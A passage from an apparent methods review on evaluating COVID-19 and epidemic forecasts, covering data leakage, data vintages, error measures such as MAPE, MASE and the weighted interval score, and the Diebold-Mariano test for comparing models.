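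Forecast errors at longer horizons are correlated even if the model is correct. Direct seven-day forecasts made on Monday and Tuesday have six days in common, so an unexpected outbreak on Thursday affects both errors. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) describes cross-validation with a gap on both sides of the test row, which deals with this kind of overlap. A gap does not help when the dynamics change, because the training data still include later waves.

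When an epidemic is growing, the greatest danger is that shuffling the rows tests a model on filling gaps instead of forecasting. Suppose cases grow by 10% a day, and a nearest-neighbour model forecasts each day's count by averaging the outcomes of the two training rows with the closest previous-day counts (lag 1). Cross-validation holds out the row in which 1,000 cases were followed by 1,100. If the rows on either side are in the training data, they are the nearest neighbours. Their counts rise from 909 to 1,000 and from 1,100 to 1,210, so the model forecasts 1,105, which is off by 5 cases.

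A forecaster who has just seen the first 1,000 can average only 1,000 and 909, so the forecast is 955, which is 145 too low. A linear regression correctly forecasts 1,100 in both cases. Shuffled cross-validation would therefore give the two methods almost equal scores, although one of them fails badly at the actual task. A shuffled test rarely reveals the ceiling on forecasts from forests and nearest neighbours.

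### Comparing the designs on real series

In *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) tested how well 11 evaluation methods predict a model's later error. Four were forms of cross-validation, two were hold-out methods and five were rolling-origin variants. They used each method to estimate the model's RMSE from the first 70% of each of 62 real series, half of them stationary. They then refitted the model on the whole 70%, measured its RMSE on the remaining 30%, and compared this with the estimate.

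One hold-out method split the series once. The other, repeated hold-out, split it at ten random points, training on the period before each point and testing on the period after it. Cerqueira and colleagues objected that earlier comparisons had favoured cross-validation by testing it on several periods and hold-out on only one.

On the 31 stationary series, shuffled cross-validation had the best average rank, followed by repeated hold-out. On the 31 non-stationary series, shuffled cross-validation was among the worst, and the two hold-out methods were best. Cross-validation tended to underestimate the error, while the methods that kept the data in time order tended to overestimate it.

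In 2020 they enlarged the collection to 174 series, of which 97 were stationary. Repeated hold-out was again best for the non-stationary series, and shuffled cross-validation was worst. For the stationary series, shuffled cross-validation had earlier ranked first but now did poorly, and blocked cross-validation was best. The earlier ranking may have been partly due to the particular 31 series used.

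These studies support a time-ordered test for epidemic data, which are far from stationary. They provide less evidence about how to forecast two weeks ahead, since all the forecasts were one step ahead. The series were also longer than most epidemic series, with at least 500 values each in the enlarged collection. But the methods ranked in roughly the same order when the estimation sets were cut to between 100 and 900 values.

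### Ways for later information to leak into a model

Leakage means fitting, choosing or running a model with information that would not have been available at the forecast origin. A study can have leakage even if it keeps its test rows separate, because the inputs may contain later information.

Centred moving averages are the clearest example because they include later counts. In the invented series, the three-day average for day 6 is (110 + 130 + 120)/3 = 120, which includes the count for day 7. Given this average and the counts for days 5 and 6, the day 7 count can be calculated exactly as 3 × 120 − 110 − 130 = 120. A regression could learn the same formula and make perfect forecasts. A centred seven-day average includes counts from the next three days. An average of the latest seven days avoids the problem.

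Decomposition splits a series into parts such as a trend, a weekly cycle and a remainder. If a researcher decomposes the whole series before splitting it into training and test data, the trend estimated for the last training days partly reflects later case counts. A model that receives this trend as an input may therefore seem to predict a later peak. Repeating the decomposition at each forecast origin, using only the data available then, avoids this problem.

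Scaling can also leak information from the test period, though less obviously. Suppose cases peak at 1,000 in the training period and 10,000 in the test period, and a researcher divides every count by the maximum of the whole series. A network whose output lies between 0 and 1 can then forecast up to 10,000 cases, whereas dividing by the training maximum would have limited it to 1,000.

Selecting features on all the data allows the test period to influence the choice of inputs. For example, a researcher with 200 search terms might keep the one with the highest correlation with cases over the whole series. A term that happened to surge during the test wave would be more likely to be selected, even though nobody could have foreseen that surge. The selection of lags in the study by Naeem and colleagues may have benefited in the same way, though there were far fewer options to choose from.

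A forecast for Thursday leaks future information if it uses Thursday's recoveries or searches as regressors. Even Wednesday's values may be unavailable if the source publishes them two days late. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a one-day-ahead model that uses statistics for the whole current day. It cannot run before midnight, so for people who work from nine to five it is effectively a same-day model.

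Fitting one model to many countries can also leak future information into the training data. If the training data include Italy up to April 2020 and the test period is March 2020 in Britain, the model has already been fitted to a European epidemic that turned after a lockdown. The split should fall on the same calendar date in every country.

Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how building the windows of lags before splitting the data affects the measured error. They trained an LSTM on 1,462 daily temperatures. Under tenfold cross-validation, building the windows before the split reduced the RMSE by up to 20.5%, from 2.89 to 2.30, compared with building them separately inside each part. With a simple hold-out split, the difference was usually below 5%. One would expect a small effect there, because windows that reach back from the first test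 days contain only past values. The study used one series and one kind of model, so the percentages may not carry over to case counts.

A pretrained forecasting model's training data can include the test data. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) found a benchmark in which three of the test data sets had been used to pretrain some of the models. It reports that these models had an advantage in mean squared error of 47% to 184% on those sets, compared with 0.3% to 14% for the best pretrained model on the other sets. (An advantage above 100% presumably means that the rivals' errors were more than twice as large.) COVID-19 counts have been public for years, so a pretrained model tested on the waves of 2021 may have been trained on them, even if the series is split correctly.

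*fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, describes two ways to avoid the problem. An organiser can keep the test data secret, or forecasters can submit predictions before the outcomes occur. Secret test data make it hard to see where a model fails, and waiting for outcomes can take months. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected its forecasts before the outcomes occurred, which makes them unusually good evidence.

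### Data vintages

Revisions can cause leakage even when every input is dated before the forecast. A data vintage is the data as they stood on a given date, before later revisions. The invented counts below are arranged by the day of the test, and each row is one vintage.

| Published on | Monday's cases | Tuesday's cases | Wednesday's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 60 | – | – |
| Wednesday | 90 | 65 | – |
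| Thursday | 98 | 95 | 70 |
| A month later | 100 | 105 | 110 |

In the data available on Thursday morning, cases appear to fall from 98 to 70 by Wednesday, but the final figures show a rise to 110. A persistence forecast, which repeats the latest value, is therefore 70 with Thursday's data and 110 with the final data. Both forecasts use data only up to Wednesday, so an ordinary hold-out or rolling-origin split would not reveal the difference.

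A faithful test therefore uses the data as they stood on each forecast date, taken from an archive such as that of Reinhart and colleagues. Otherwise, as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns, a model may appear better only because it had better information. If a model is trained on complete counts and then receives an incomplete count, such as 70, as its latest lag, it will treat the missing results as a real fall in cases. The researcher can instead train it on counts published equally soon after the dates they cover, or first estimate how many results are still to come.

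### Leakage in published research

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 papers that criticised the use of machine learning in 17 fields. All 22 had found leakage, affecting 294 papers in total. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page had grown to 41 papers from 30 fields, with 648 affected papers.

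An error rate cannot be calculated from these totals, because Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers that reported errors. Some of the reviews they list do give a rate for their own field. Errors affected 11 of 58 papers in a review of software engineering and 156 of 171 in a review of law. None of the listed reviews covers epidemic forecasting, so the error rate in that field is unknown.

In a case study comparing machine learning with regression, Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in all four papers claiming that complex models such as random forests predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, a linear method for yes-or-no outcomes. In one paper, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. In another, they had used inputs that were stand-ins for the outcome. After correction, the complex models did not perform substantively better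 than logistic regression.

The leaks also affected the logistic regressions, but the effects did not cancel out. This makes sense because a flexible model can use leaked information that a linear one cannot represent. A comparison between a forest and an ARDL model may therefore be unfair even if both are given the same leaky data.

### Which wave an 80/20 split tests

Many studies train on the first 80% of a series and test on the last 20%. The date the researcher downloaded the data then determines which part of the epidemic falls in the test set. The table shows this split for English daily counts that start on 1 March 2020.

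| Last day of data | Test period | The epidemic in England during the test |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2020 | 26 July – 31 August 2020 | Low summer counts |
| 31 January 2021 | 26 November 2020 – 31 January 2021 | Record winter wave, then a fall under lockdown |
| 30 June 2021 | 26 March – 30 June 2021 | Low spring counts, then growth with Delta |
| 31 December 2021 | 20 August – 31 December 2021 | High autumn counts, then the Omicron surge |

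A random forest trained on raw counts could have produced forecasts as high as any count in the first and third test periods, because an earlier wave had been higher. In the other two, cases rose above the highest count in its training data, so its forecasts would have been too low. Two researchers could therefore run the same code on the same country's data, split it correctly, and still reach opposite conclusions about whether random forests beat linear regression because they downloaded the data five months apart.

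Changing the proportions to 70/30 or 90/10 only moves the boundary. A rolling-origin evaluation that began in June 2020 and ran to the end of 2021 would cover all four periods. Its early forecasts would come from models trained on only three months of data, which puts flexible methods at a disadvantage. The study should report the errors for each wave separately, both because of this early disadvantage and because a long wave contributes more days to an average than a short one.

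## Error measures and simple baselines

Even with a correct split, the ranking of models can depend on the error measure. Suppose the test data contain a quiet day with 10 cases and a peak day with 10,000. Model A misses by 10 cases on the quiet day and 500 on the peak day, while model B misses by 1 and 1,500.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 255 | 750.5 |
| RMSE | 354 | 1,061 |
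| MAPE | 52.5% | 12.5% |
| R² | 0.995 | 0.955 |

Model A has the lower error on every measure except MAPE. MAE and RMSE depend almost entirely on the error on the peak day, whereas most of model A's MAPE comes from an error of ten cases. A hospital preparing for the peak would prefer model A, and an official watching for the start of a new wave might prefer model B. Total error divided by total cases is also a percentage measure, but it is lower for model A (5.1%) than for model B (15.0%).

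### Why MAPE favours low forecasts

A forecast that is too low can be at most 100% wrong, because the lowest possible forecast is zero, but a forecast that is too high has no such limit. Suppose there are 100 cases this week and the number is equally likely to halve or double by next week. A forecast of 50 is either exactly right or 75% too low, so its average error is 37.5%. A forecast of 100 has an average error of 75%, and a forecast of 125, the average outcome, has one of 94%. In this example, a model that always forecast a fall in cases would have the lowest MAPE.

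MAPE is also unreliable when case counts are near zero. A forecast of 5 on a day with 1 case has an error of 400%, and on a day with no cases the percentage error is infinite or undefined. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, found such values in ordinary business and financial series. A country that publishes nothing on Sundays would have the same problem every week.

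A common variant, symmetric MAPE, divides each error by the average of the forecast and the count. Despite its name, it penalises a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount, as Hewamalage and colleagues point out. If the count is 100, a forecast of 50 has an error of 67%, while a forecast of 150 has an error of 40%. On a day with no cases, every forecast above zero has an error of 200%, whether it is 1 or 1,000.

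Some health studies judge their models by MAPE alone. *Forecasting national and regional level intensive care unit bed demand during COVID-19*, a study of Italy, cites a scale on which a MAPE below 10% is accurate, 10–20% is good and 20–50% is reasonable. *Regional differences in the utilisation of antenatal care* calls a MAPE of up to 10% "highly accurate". The main standard in *Comparative effectiveness analysis of univariate time-series forecasting models for disease mortality rates* is nearly the same scale.

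These labels don't account for how hard the series is to forecast. When case counts grow by 26% a day, a persistence forecast for the next day is 21% too low, so a model with a MAPE of 12% would be good. When counts change by only 2% a day, persistence has an error of about 2%, so a model with a MAPE of 9% would be poor despite its top grade.

### R-squared and cumulative counts

A trend inflates R-squared because it increases the spread of the counts. A model with an RMSE of 100 cases has an R-squared of 0.99 if the test counts have a standard deviation of 1,000, but an R-squared of 0 if the standard deviation is 100. The same RMSE can therefore give a much higher R-squared during a wave than during a quiet month.

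Another problem is that some software reports the squared correlation as R-squared, which doesn't penalize consistent bias. Forecasts that are double the true count every day correlate perfectly with it. Hewamalage and colleagues show an example in which a heavily biased model has a higher correlation than one that is plainly closer to the data.

Almost any model looks good when its percentage error is calculated on cumulative counts. Suppose a country has had 1,000,000 cases and reports 10,000 more each day. A model that predicts no new cases tomorrow is 100% wrong about the daily count but only 1% wrong about the cumulative total. If it predicts no new cases for a week, its error in the total at the end of that week is 6.5%, which is still within the top grade. Tomorrow's error is 10,000 cases on either measure, because today's total is already known, but the cumulative percentage is much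 smaller because its denominator includes every earlier case.

*Evaluating data-driven methods for short-term forecasts of cumulative SARS-CoV2 cases* used MAPE to score forecasts of cumulative totals one to four weeks ahead. Its rolling forecast origin is sound, but its percentage errors are a poor measure of how well the methods forecast new cases.

Fitting a model to cumulative counts can also make estimates look more precise than they are. *Temporal Variations in the Effective Reproduction Number* explains that neighbouring totals are highly correlated, which violates the assumption of independent observations in standard least squares. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* compared published estimates of the reproduction number, only 16 in all, and found that the typical confidence interval was about 85% narrower when researchers had used cumulative counts.

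### Means, medians and training losses

When tomorrow's count is uncertain, the best single forecast depends on the error measure. The mean of the possible values minimises the expected squared error, and the median minimises the expected absolute error. For percentage errors, the best forecast is lower than the median. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) calculates these forecasts for a skewed distribution with a mean of 2. Multiplied by 100 to resemble case counts, they are 200 for squared error, 168 for absolute error and 69 for percentage error.

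| Forecast | RMSE | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (mean) | 141 | 108 | 127% |
| 168 (median) | 145 | 105 | 105% |
| 69 (best for MAPE) | 193 | 139 | 69% |

All three forecasts use exactly the same knowledge of the future, so the differences have nothing to do with forecasting skill.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that comparisons can mislead when the error measure does not match the quantity being forecast. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, a "statistician" who knew how the data were generated forecast the true mean each day, while a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. Over 100,000 days, the statistician had the lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) and a far lower percentage error. When the statistician forecast the median instead, the absolute error fell to 0.86, below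 the pessimist's.

Whether a model forecasts the mean or the median depends on its training loss, the error measure that fitting minimises. Least squares produces forecasts of the mean, as do ordinary random forests and nearest neighbours, which average past counts. Support vector regression comes closer to the median, which gives it an advantage over a least-squares ARDL model. In the table, that advantage is only about 3% on MAE but 22 percentage points on MAPE.

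Some evidence suggests that the choice of measure often matters little when results are averaged over many series. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* compared forecasting methods in a large empirical study and found only small discrepancies between the rankings produced by different measures, especially measures of the same type. In a single epidemic, however, a few very high or very low days can still decide the result, as they did for models A and B. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters the measure in advance or asking them for a specific quantity, such as the mean or the median.

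### Why persistence is hard to beat

Another baseline is the same-day-last-week forecast, which repeats the count from seven days earlier. It is often more accurate than persistence for daily data because it reproduces the weekly reporting cycle. If a country reports 600 cases on Sunday and 1,000 on Monday, persistence is off by 400 on Monday. If cases are growing by 10% a week, the previous Monday had 909, so the weekly baseline is off by only 91. But when cases grow by 26% a day with little weekly pattern, persistence is off by about 200 cases in 1,000 and the weekly baseline by about 800. A study should report both, since either can be easy to beat.

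At short horizons, persistence is hard to beat because the epidemic has barely had time to change. Suppose cases are growing by 2% a day from 1,000, and random noise in the daily counts has a standard deviation of 100 cases. Tomorrow's expected increase is only 20, so adding it to the forecast reduces the RMSE by just 1%, from 143 to 141. A week ahead, the expected increase is 149, and adding it reduces the RMSE by 31%, from 205 to 141. Smoothing today's noisy count with a simple average would help at both horizons.

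A study that tests its models one day ahead is therefore mostly testing how they handle noise. Its graphs may still look impressive, because even a one-day persistence forecast, which is the true series shifted by a day, almost coincides with the true series on a graph of several months. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that readers notice the small horizontal distance between the lines, although the error is the vertical distance.

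### Scaled errors

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which Hyndman and Koehler proposed, builds a baseline into the measure:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE on the test days}}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-1}|}$$

The denominator of the MASE is the average error of one-day persistence forecasts over the $T$ training days. In the invented series, the six training counts (50, 60, 80, 100, 110 and 130) change by 16 a day on average. Dividing each MAE by 16 gives a MASE of 2.2 for the linear regression (MAE 34.5), 0.6 for the two nearest neighbours (MAE 10) and 0.9 for persistence (MAE 15).

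MASE can handle days with no cases, and it allows comparisons between countries of different sizes. Franses (2015) also supports it in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* because it suits the standard statistical tests for comparing two models' errors. For a single series, however, MASE ranks models in the same order as MAE, because it divides every model's MAE by the same number.

A model can have a MASE above 1 and still be more accurate than persistence, because the denominator comes from the training days and an epidemic may be much larger by the test period. If daily counts changed by 50 a day during a summer training period and by 500 a day during a winter test period, one-day persistence would have a MASE of 10 on the test data. A model with half the error of persistence would still have a MASE of 5. Longer horizons cause a similar problem, because a seven-day forecast is harder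 than the one-day forecasts in the denominator.

For a single country, a clearer measure is each model's MAE divided by the persistence baseline's MAE for the same test days and horizon. A ratio below 1 means the model beat the baseline. The ratio is 2.3 for the linear regression and 0.67 for the nearest neighbours.

### Scoring a range instead of a number

Forecasts often come as ranges, and a good range is narrow but still contains the outcome. The interval score combines both requirements. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, define it for an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should miss the outcome $y$ with probability $\alpha$:

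$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\ l-y) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\ y-u)$$

An 80% interval has an $\alpha$ of 0.2, so an outcome outside the interval adds 10 points to the score for each case it misses by. If the interval runs from 800 to 1,200, an outcome of 1,000 scores 400, which is the interval's width. An outcome of 1,300 misses by 100 cases, so it scores 400 + 10 × 100 = 1,400.

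The weighted interval score (WIS) combines $K$ such intervals with the error of the median forecast $m$:

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

With this one interval, a median of 1,000 and an outcome of 1,300, the WIS is (150 + 140)/1.5 = 193. Widening the interval to 600 to 1,400 lowers the WIS to 153. If the outcome is 1,000, however, the narrower interval scores better (27 against 53). For a single-number forecast, the WIS equals the absolute error, so it is measured in cases.

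WIS values from different papers are not always comparable. *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* (McDonald, Bien and colleagues, 2021) sums the terms instead of averaging them and uses different weights, which gives 880 rather than 193 in this example.

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals, and should be about 80% for 80% intervals. High coverage alone doesn't make a forecast good, because an interval from zero to a million would always contain the outcome. Bracher and colleagues compared two influenza models whose 80% intervals were similar in width but covered 88% and 100% of outcomes. Both models' intervals were too wide by the 80% standard, but the model with 100% coverage had the better WIS because its penalties for missed outcomes were smaller.

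Scores for ranges can also rank the same forecasts differently. In an example from Bracher and colleagues, two forecasts have means of 60 and 80, and the outcome is 190. The logarithmic score, which depends on the probability each forecast gave to 190, is better for the lower forecast because its distribution is wider. The weighted interval score (WIS), for which smaller values are better, is 88.9 for the higher forecast and 105.3 for the lower one, because the higher forecast's quantiles are closer to 190 (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022, *Correction*).

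### Scoring on a logarithmic scale

MAE and the WIS give most weight to large countries and high peaks. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, propose taking logarithms of both the forecasts and the counts before scoring. If $y_0$ is the last known count and the forecast is for $t$ days later, with an average daily growth rate of $r$ in reality and $\hat{r}$ in the forecast, then

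$$|\ln \hat{y}_t - \ln y_t| = |\ln(y_0 e^{\hat{r}t}) - \ln(y_0 e^{rt})| = t\,|\hat{r} - r|$$

The error on the logarithmic scale is therefore the error in the growth rate multiplied by the horizon. Suppose cases stay at 1,000 for two weeks, and two models' daily growth rates are off by 0.05 in opposite directions. One model forecasts 2,014 cases and the other 497. Their absolute errors are 1,014 and 503, but on the logarithmic scale both errors are 0.7. The logarithmic scale also removes MAPE's bias toward low forecasts. In the earlier example, where 100 cases either halve or double, forecasts of 50, 100 and 200 all have the same expected absolute error on the logarithmic scale.

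Bosse and colleagues applied both scales to seven models from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, covering 32 countries between March 2021 and December 2022. They added 1 to every count before taking logarithms. The two scales mostly ranked the models in the same order for a single forecast, but the average rankings changed noticeably.

The Hub's ensemble, which combined the teams' forecasts, came first on both scales. For case forecasts two weeks ahead, the results for the ILM-EKF model and the Hub's persistence baseline changed most between scales. ILM-EKF did better on the logarithmic scale because it had often overshot, which that scale penalizes less. The baseline did worse because its forecast ranges often reached down to zero, making them extremely wide in relative terms.

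The two scales emphasise different failures. In Germany, the ensemble predicted further growth in May 2022 when cases were already falling, which added a lot to its ordinary score. In July 2021, it missed an upswing from low numbers, which hardly affected the ordinary score but raised its score much more on the logarithmic scale.

Neither the ordinary nor the logarithmic scale is right for every purpose. Bracher and colleagues argue that places and times with many cases deserve more weight because they matter most for public health. Logarithmic scores are unreliable when counts are close to zero, and the constant added to each count affects how much weight small countries get. Bosse and colleagues recommend using both scales. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* reports the WIS of projections for England on the logarithmic scale.

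Researchers need to take logarithms before scoring. Bosse and colleagues show that taking the logarithm of a finished score instead rewards forecasters for giving ranges that are too narrow.

### Growth phases and turning points

A health official may care more about some errors than others. If each missing hospital bed does four times as much harm as each empty one, expected harm is lowest when the number of beds has an 80% chance of covering demand. The model with the lowest MAE could estimate that number poorly, because MAE gives equal weight to shortages and surpluses of the same size.

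Average error also doesn't always show whether a model gives any warning of a new wave. Persistence gives none, because it never forecasts a turn. Over 100 days with two turning points, another model could be a week late at both and still have the lowest average error because it did well on the other days.

McDonald and colleagues tested upswings separately. They defined a hotspot as an American hospital region where weekly cases had risen by at least 25% from the week before. About 27% of their observations in the second half of 2020 met this definition. They also compared periods when cases were rising, flat or falling. Adding medical claims, symptom surveys or Google searches to an autoregressive model improved forecasts overall, but the largest gains came when cases were flat or falling. Only searches about loss of smell or taste notably improved forecasts when cases were rising, which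 is probably when officials would most need the improvement.

Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains why it is misleading to test a model only on the weeks that turned out to be peaks. Suppose next week's count is equally likely to be 800, 1,000 or 1,200, and nothing known today helps to predict which. The best forecast is 1,000, but it is 200 too low in every week that reaches 1,200. A model that forecasts 1,200 every week would have no error in those weeks, although it is useless as a warning.

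Tichy recommends grouping the results by what the model forecast. For warnings of a new wave, the researcher would take all the weeks in which the model predicted growth of at least 25% and count how often that growth occurred. The researcher would also count the upswings the model missed, because a model that gave only one warning in a year, and was right, would otherwise have a perfect record.

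## What one series can show about two models

A fair comparison with a correct split and a sensible error measure still leaves the researcher with one set of test days. Readers tend to use the error table from those days to answer three different questions:

1. Which model had the lower error on these days?
2. Which would have the lower error on further days from the same process?
3. Which is better for epidemics in general?

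The table is enough to show which model did better on the test days, and no statistical test can add to that. Predicting which model will do better on further days also requires each model's daily errors, which show how much the gap between the models varies and how long it lasts. Most studies publish only the average errors. A claim about epidemics in general needs data from many epidemics, and all 115 test days come from one wave.

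### The loss differential and the Diebold-Mariano test

The loss differential $d_t$ is one model's error on day $t$ minus the other's. In the invented series, linear regression was off by 22 cases on day 7 and 47 on day 8, while the two-nearest-neighbours model was off by 0 and 20. With absolute errors, the loss differentials are 22 and 27. Their average, 24.5, is the difference between the two models' mean absolute errors.

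In 1995 Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a test of whether the expected loss differential is zero. For $n$ test days and a horizon of $h$ days, the statistic is

$$\text{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V/n}} \qquad\qquad \hat V = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k$$

where $\bar d$ is the average loss differential, $\hat\gamma_0$ its variance and $\hat\gamma_k$ the covariance between values $k$ days apart. $\hat V$ is the long-run variance, which allows for the fact that neighbouring days repeat some of the same information. The sum stops at $h-1$ because the errors of ideal forecasts are correlated only while the forecast periods overlap. A statistic beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe the calculation as essentially a robust t-statistic, and credit the test's quick success to its simplicity and to the many error measures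 it accepts.

The normal distribution is a poor guide when there are few test days. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a correction in 1997, which multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

and compares the result with a t-distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. With 115 test days, the factor is 0.996 for one-day forecasts and 0.94 for seven-day forecasts, so it changes little. For the two invented days the statistic is 13.9, which would be overwhelming evidence under the normal distribution. After the correction it is 9.8, with a p-value of 0.065.

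In small samples the estimated long-run variance can even be negative. If the variance is 1 and the covariance between neighbouring days is −0.6, the estimate for a two-day horizon is 1 + 2(−0.6) = −0.2, which has no real square root. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, show that this happens frequently with forecasts several steps ahead, and examine estimators that are always positive. With very few forecasts, no correction helps much. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, planned to use the test on real series but dropped it because three forecast origins per series gave it no power to detect a difference.

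The test does not depend on how the models work, and their errors may be biased or correlated with each other. It does assume that the loss differential is stationary, which means that its mean, variance and autocorrelations stay the same throughout the test period, and that the autocorrelations fade as the gap between dates grows. Epidemics can violate this assumption. Errors measured in cases grow as a wave grows, so the variance changes. The mean changes too if, for example, a random forest trained on raw counts forecasts about as well as a regression until cases pass their previous record, and then does worse. Measuring errors on the logarithmic scale reduces the change in variance but not the change in mean.

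### 115 days that count as six

A model often loses for many days in a row for a single reason, such as a ceiling on its forecasts. If the loss differential has a correlation of $\rho$ from one day to the next, and the correlation fades steadily with distance, the test days carry about as much information about the average as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent days. For 115 days and a correlation of 0.9, this is 115 × 0.1/1.9, or about 6.

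Suppose one model's error is 50 cases lower on average over those 115 days, and the loss differential has a standard deviation of 150. The test result then depends on how many of the differential's autocorrelations the researcher includes in the long-run variance.

| Correlations included | Standard error | DM statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 3.57 | 0.0004 |
| Up to 6 days apart | 43 | 1.16 | 0.24 |
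| All | 61 | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The standard formula includes no correlations between days for one-day forecasts, and for seven-day forecasts it includes correlations between days up to six apart. Software that uses this formula would therefore report very strong evidence in the one-day case, although the data contain almost none. A researcher can check whether the loss differential is still correlated beyond $h-1$ days and include more terms if it is. But these correlations are hard to estimate from what amounts to six observations, so the corrected p-value is also rough.

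### Why a tiny p-value says nothing about the next wave

Even if the days were independent, the test would only show which model is better while the process stays the same. Suppose neither model is better on average across waves, but one usually does better in any given wave, perhaps because the wave is steep or breaks a record. Let the mean loss differential vary between waves with a standard deviation of 200 cases, and let each wave have 115 independent test days, with a standard deviation of 150 cases in the daily loss differential within a wave.

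The Diebold-Mariano test would find a significant difference in 89% of these waves. Each model would be favoured in half of the significant results, and the winner of one wave would have a 50% chance of winning the next. Lengthening the test period to 1,000 days per wave would raise the share of significant results to 96%, but the chance of the same model winning the next wave would still be 50%.

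Data from more waves would help, because the difference between the models' errors varies from wave to wave. If one model's true advantage averaged 50 cases over all waves, a researcher would need about 125 independent waves for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. No country has had nearly that many. The published evidence is consistent with large differences between test periods, since three of the four methods ranked in a different order for deaths in the two versions of the study by Naeem and colleagues.

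### Comparing forecasts and comparing models

Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, objects that the Diebold-Mariano test was meant to compare forecasts, but much of the later literature uses it to compare models, by holding back part of the data and forecasting it as if it were unknown. A model can produce many different sets of forecasts, depending on its lags, training window and preprocessing. If a regression on raw counts loses to a neural network, a regression on growth rates might still have won.

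Diebold prefers to compare models with procedures that use the full sample, such as the AIC and other information criteria, because they are simpler and more compelling. These criteria work well for choosing between two ARDL models. They are much less useful for comparing an ARDL model with a random forest, which has no likelihood and no simple count of coefficients, so held-out forecasts are often the only practical common measure. Hansen and Timmermann point out that the test would have had limited success if it had applied only to judgmental forecasts, such as those in surveys, because there are few of them.

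The test can be unreliable for nested models, where one model is a special case of the other. An AR model is an ARDL model whose coefficients on the other series are zero. If those coefficients are in fact zero, both models give the same forecasts once they have enough training data. The average loss differential and its standard error then both shrink towards zero, and their ratio need not follow a normal distribution. In a short series, the larger model also tends to forecast slightly worse because estimating the unnecessary coefficients adds error.

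Machine-learning models can have the same problem. Since any number $z$ equals $\max(0, z) - \max(0, -z)$, a network with two ReLU units can reproduce any linear regression on the same inputs. If the true relation is linear, the network and the regression differ only in estimation error. *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) handles such cases by adding a small random disturbance to the numerator and denominator of the test statistic, so the researcher doesn't have to know beforehand whether the models overlap.

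### Ten equally good models and one wave

Suppose ten models are equally good, each with a long-run mean absolute error of 100 cases. In any one wave, each model's error varies independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 15 cases. On average, the best model in a wave will have an error of 77 and the worst an error of 123. In about 63% of waves, a test of the best against the worst will show a significant difference at the 5% level, because the researcher chose the pair after seeing the results. In the next wave, the best model's expected error is still 100, and it has a one-in-ten chance of having the lowest error again.

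Researchers usually try more candidates than the table lists. If they tried each of the ten models with five sets of lags and four random seeds, the best of the 200 versions would have an average error of 59, provided all the versions were independent. Versions of the same model tend to have similar errors, so the real effect is smaller. Readers can correct for it only if the study reports how many versions the researchers tried.

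The remedy is to test the winner on data that were not used to choose it. Ebrahim and colleagues did this in a study of 7,200 simulated series covering 36 scenarios. They first compared TimesFM-3, a neural network that Google pretrained on many other series, with the best method in each scenario, and found that its error was at most 1.31 times the best method's. When they chose the best method on half of the series and measured the ratio on the other half, the maximum was 1.32. Chance had little influence on the choice because each scenario had 200 series, but a comparison on a single wave lacks that protection.

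Researchers can also select the data. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ranked 13 forecasting methods on 13 well-known data sets. Depending on which four data sets they chose, a typical number for a published study, they could make any of 46% of the methods come first and any of 77% finish in the top three. Testing on six data sets instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. They use "cherry-picking" for accidental choices as well as deliberate ones, so the term also covers a researcher who downloads one country's data without preferring any method.

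### What forecasting research found with many series

Testing methods on many series is the direct way to find out which are better in general. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, complained that claims for machine learning often rested on one or a few series, very short horizons, and comparisons without a benchmark. They took 1,045 monthly series, mostly from business and economics, held back the last 18 months of each, and compared ten machine-learning methods with eight statistical ones. The table gives the symmetric MAPE of selected methods for forecasts one month ahead.

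| Method | Symmetric MAPE |
|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing, chosen automatically | 7.1% |
| ARIMA | 7.2% |
| Bayesian neural network | 8.2% |
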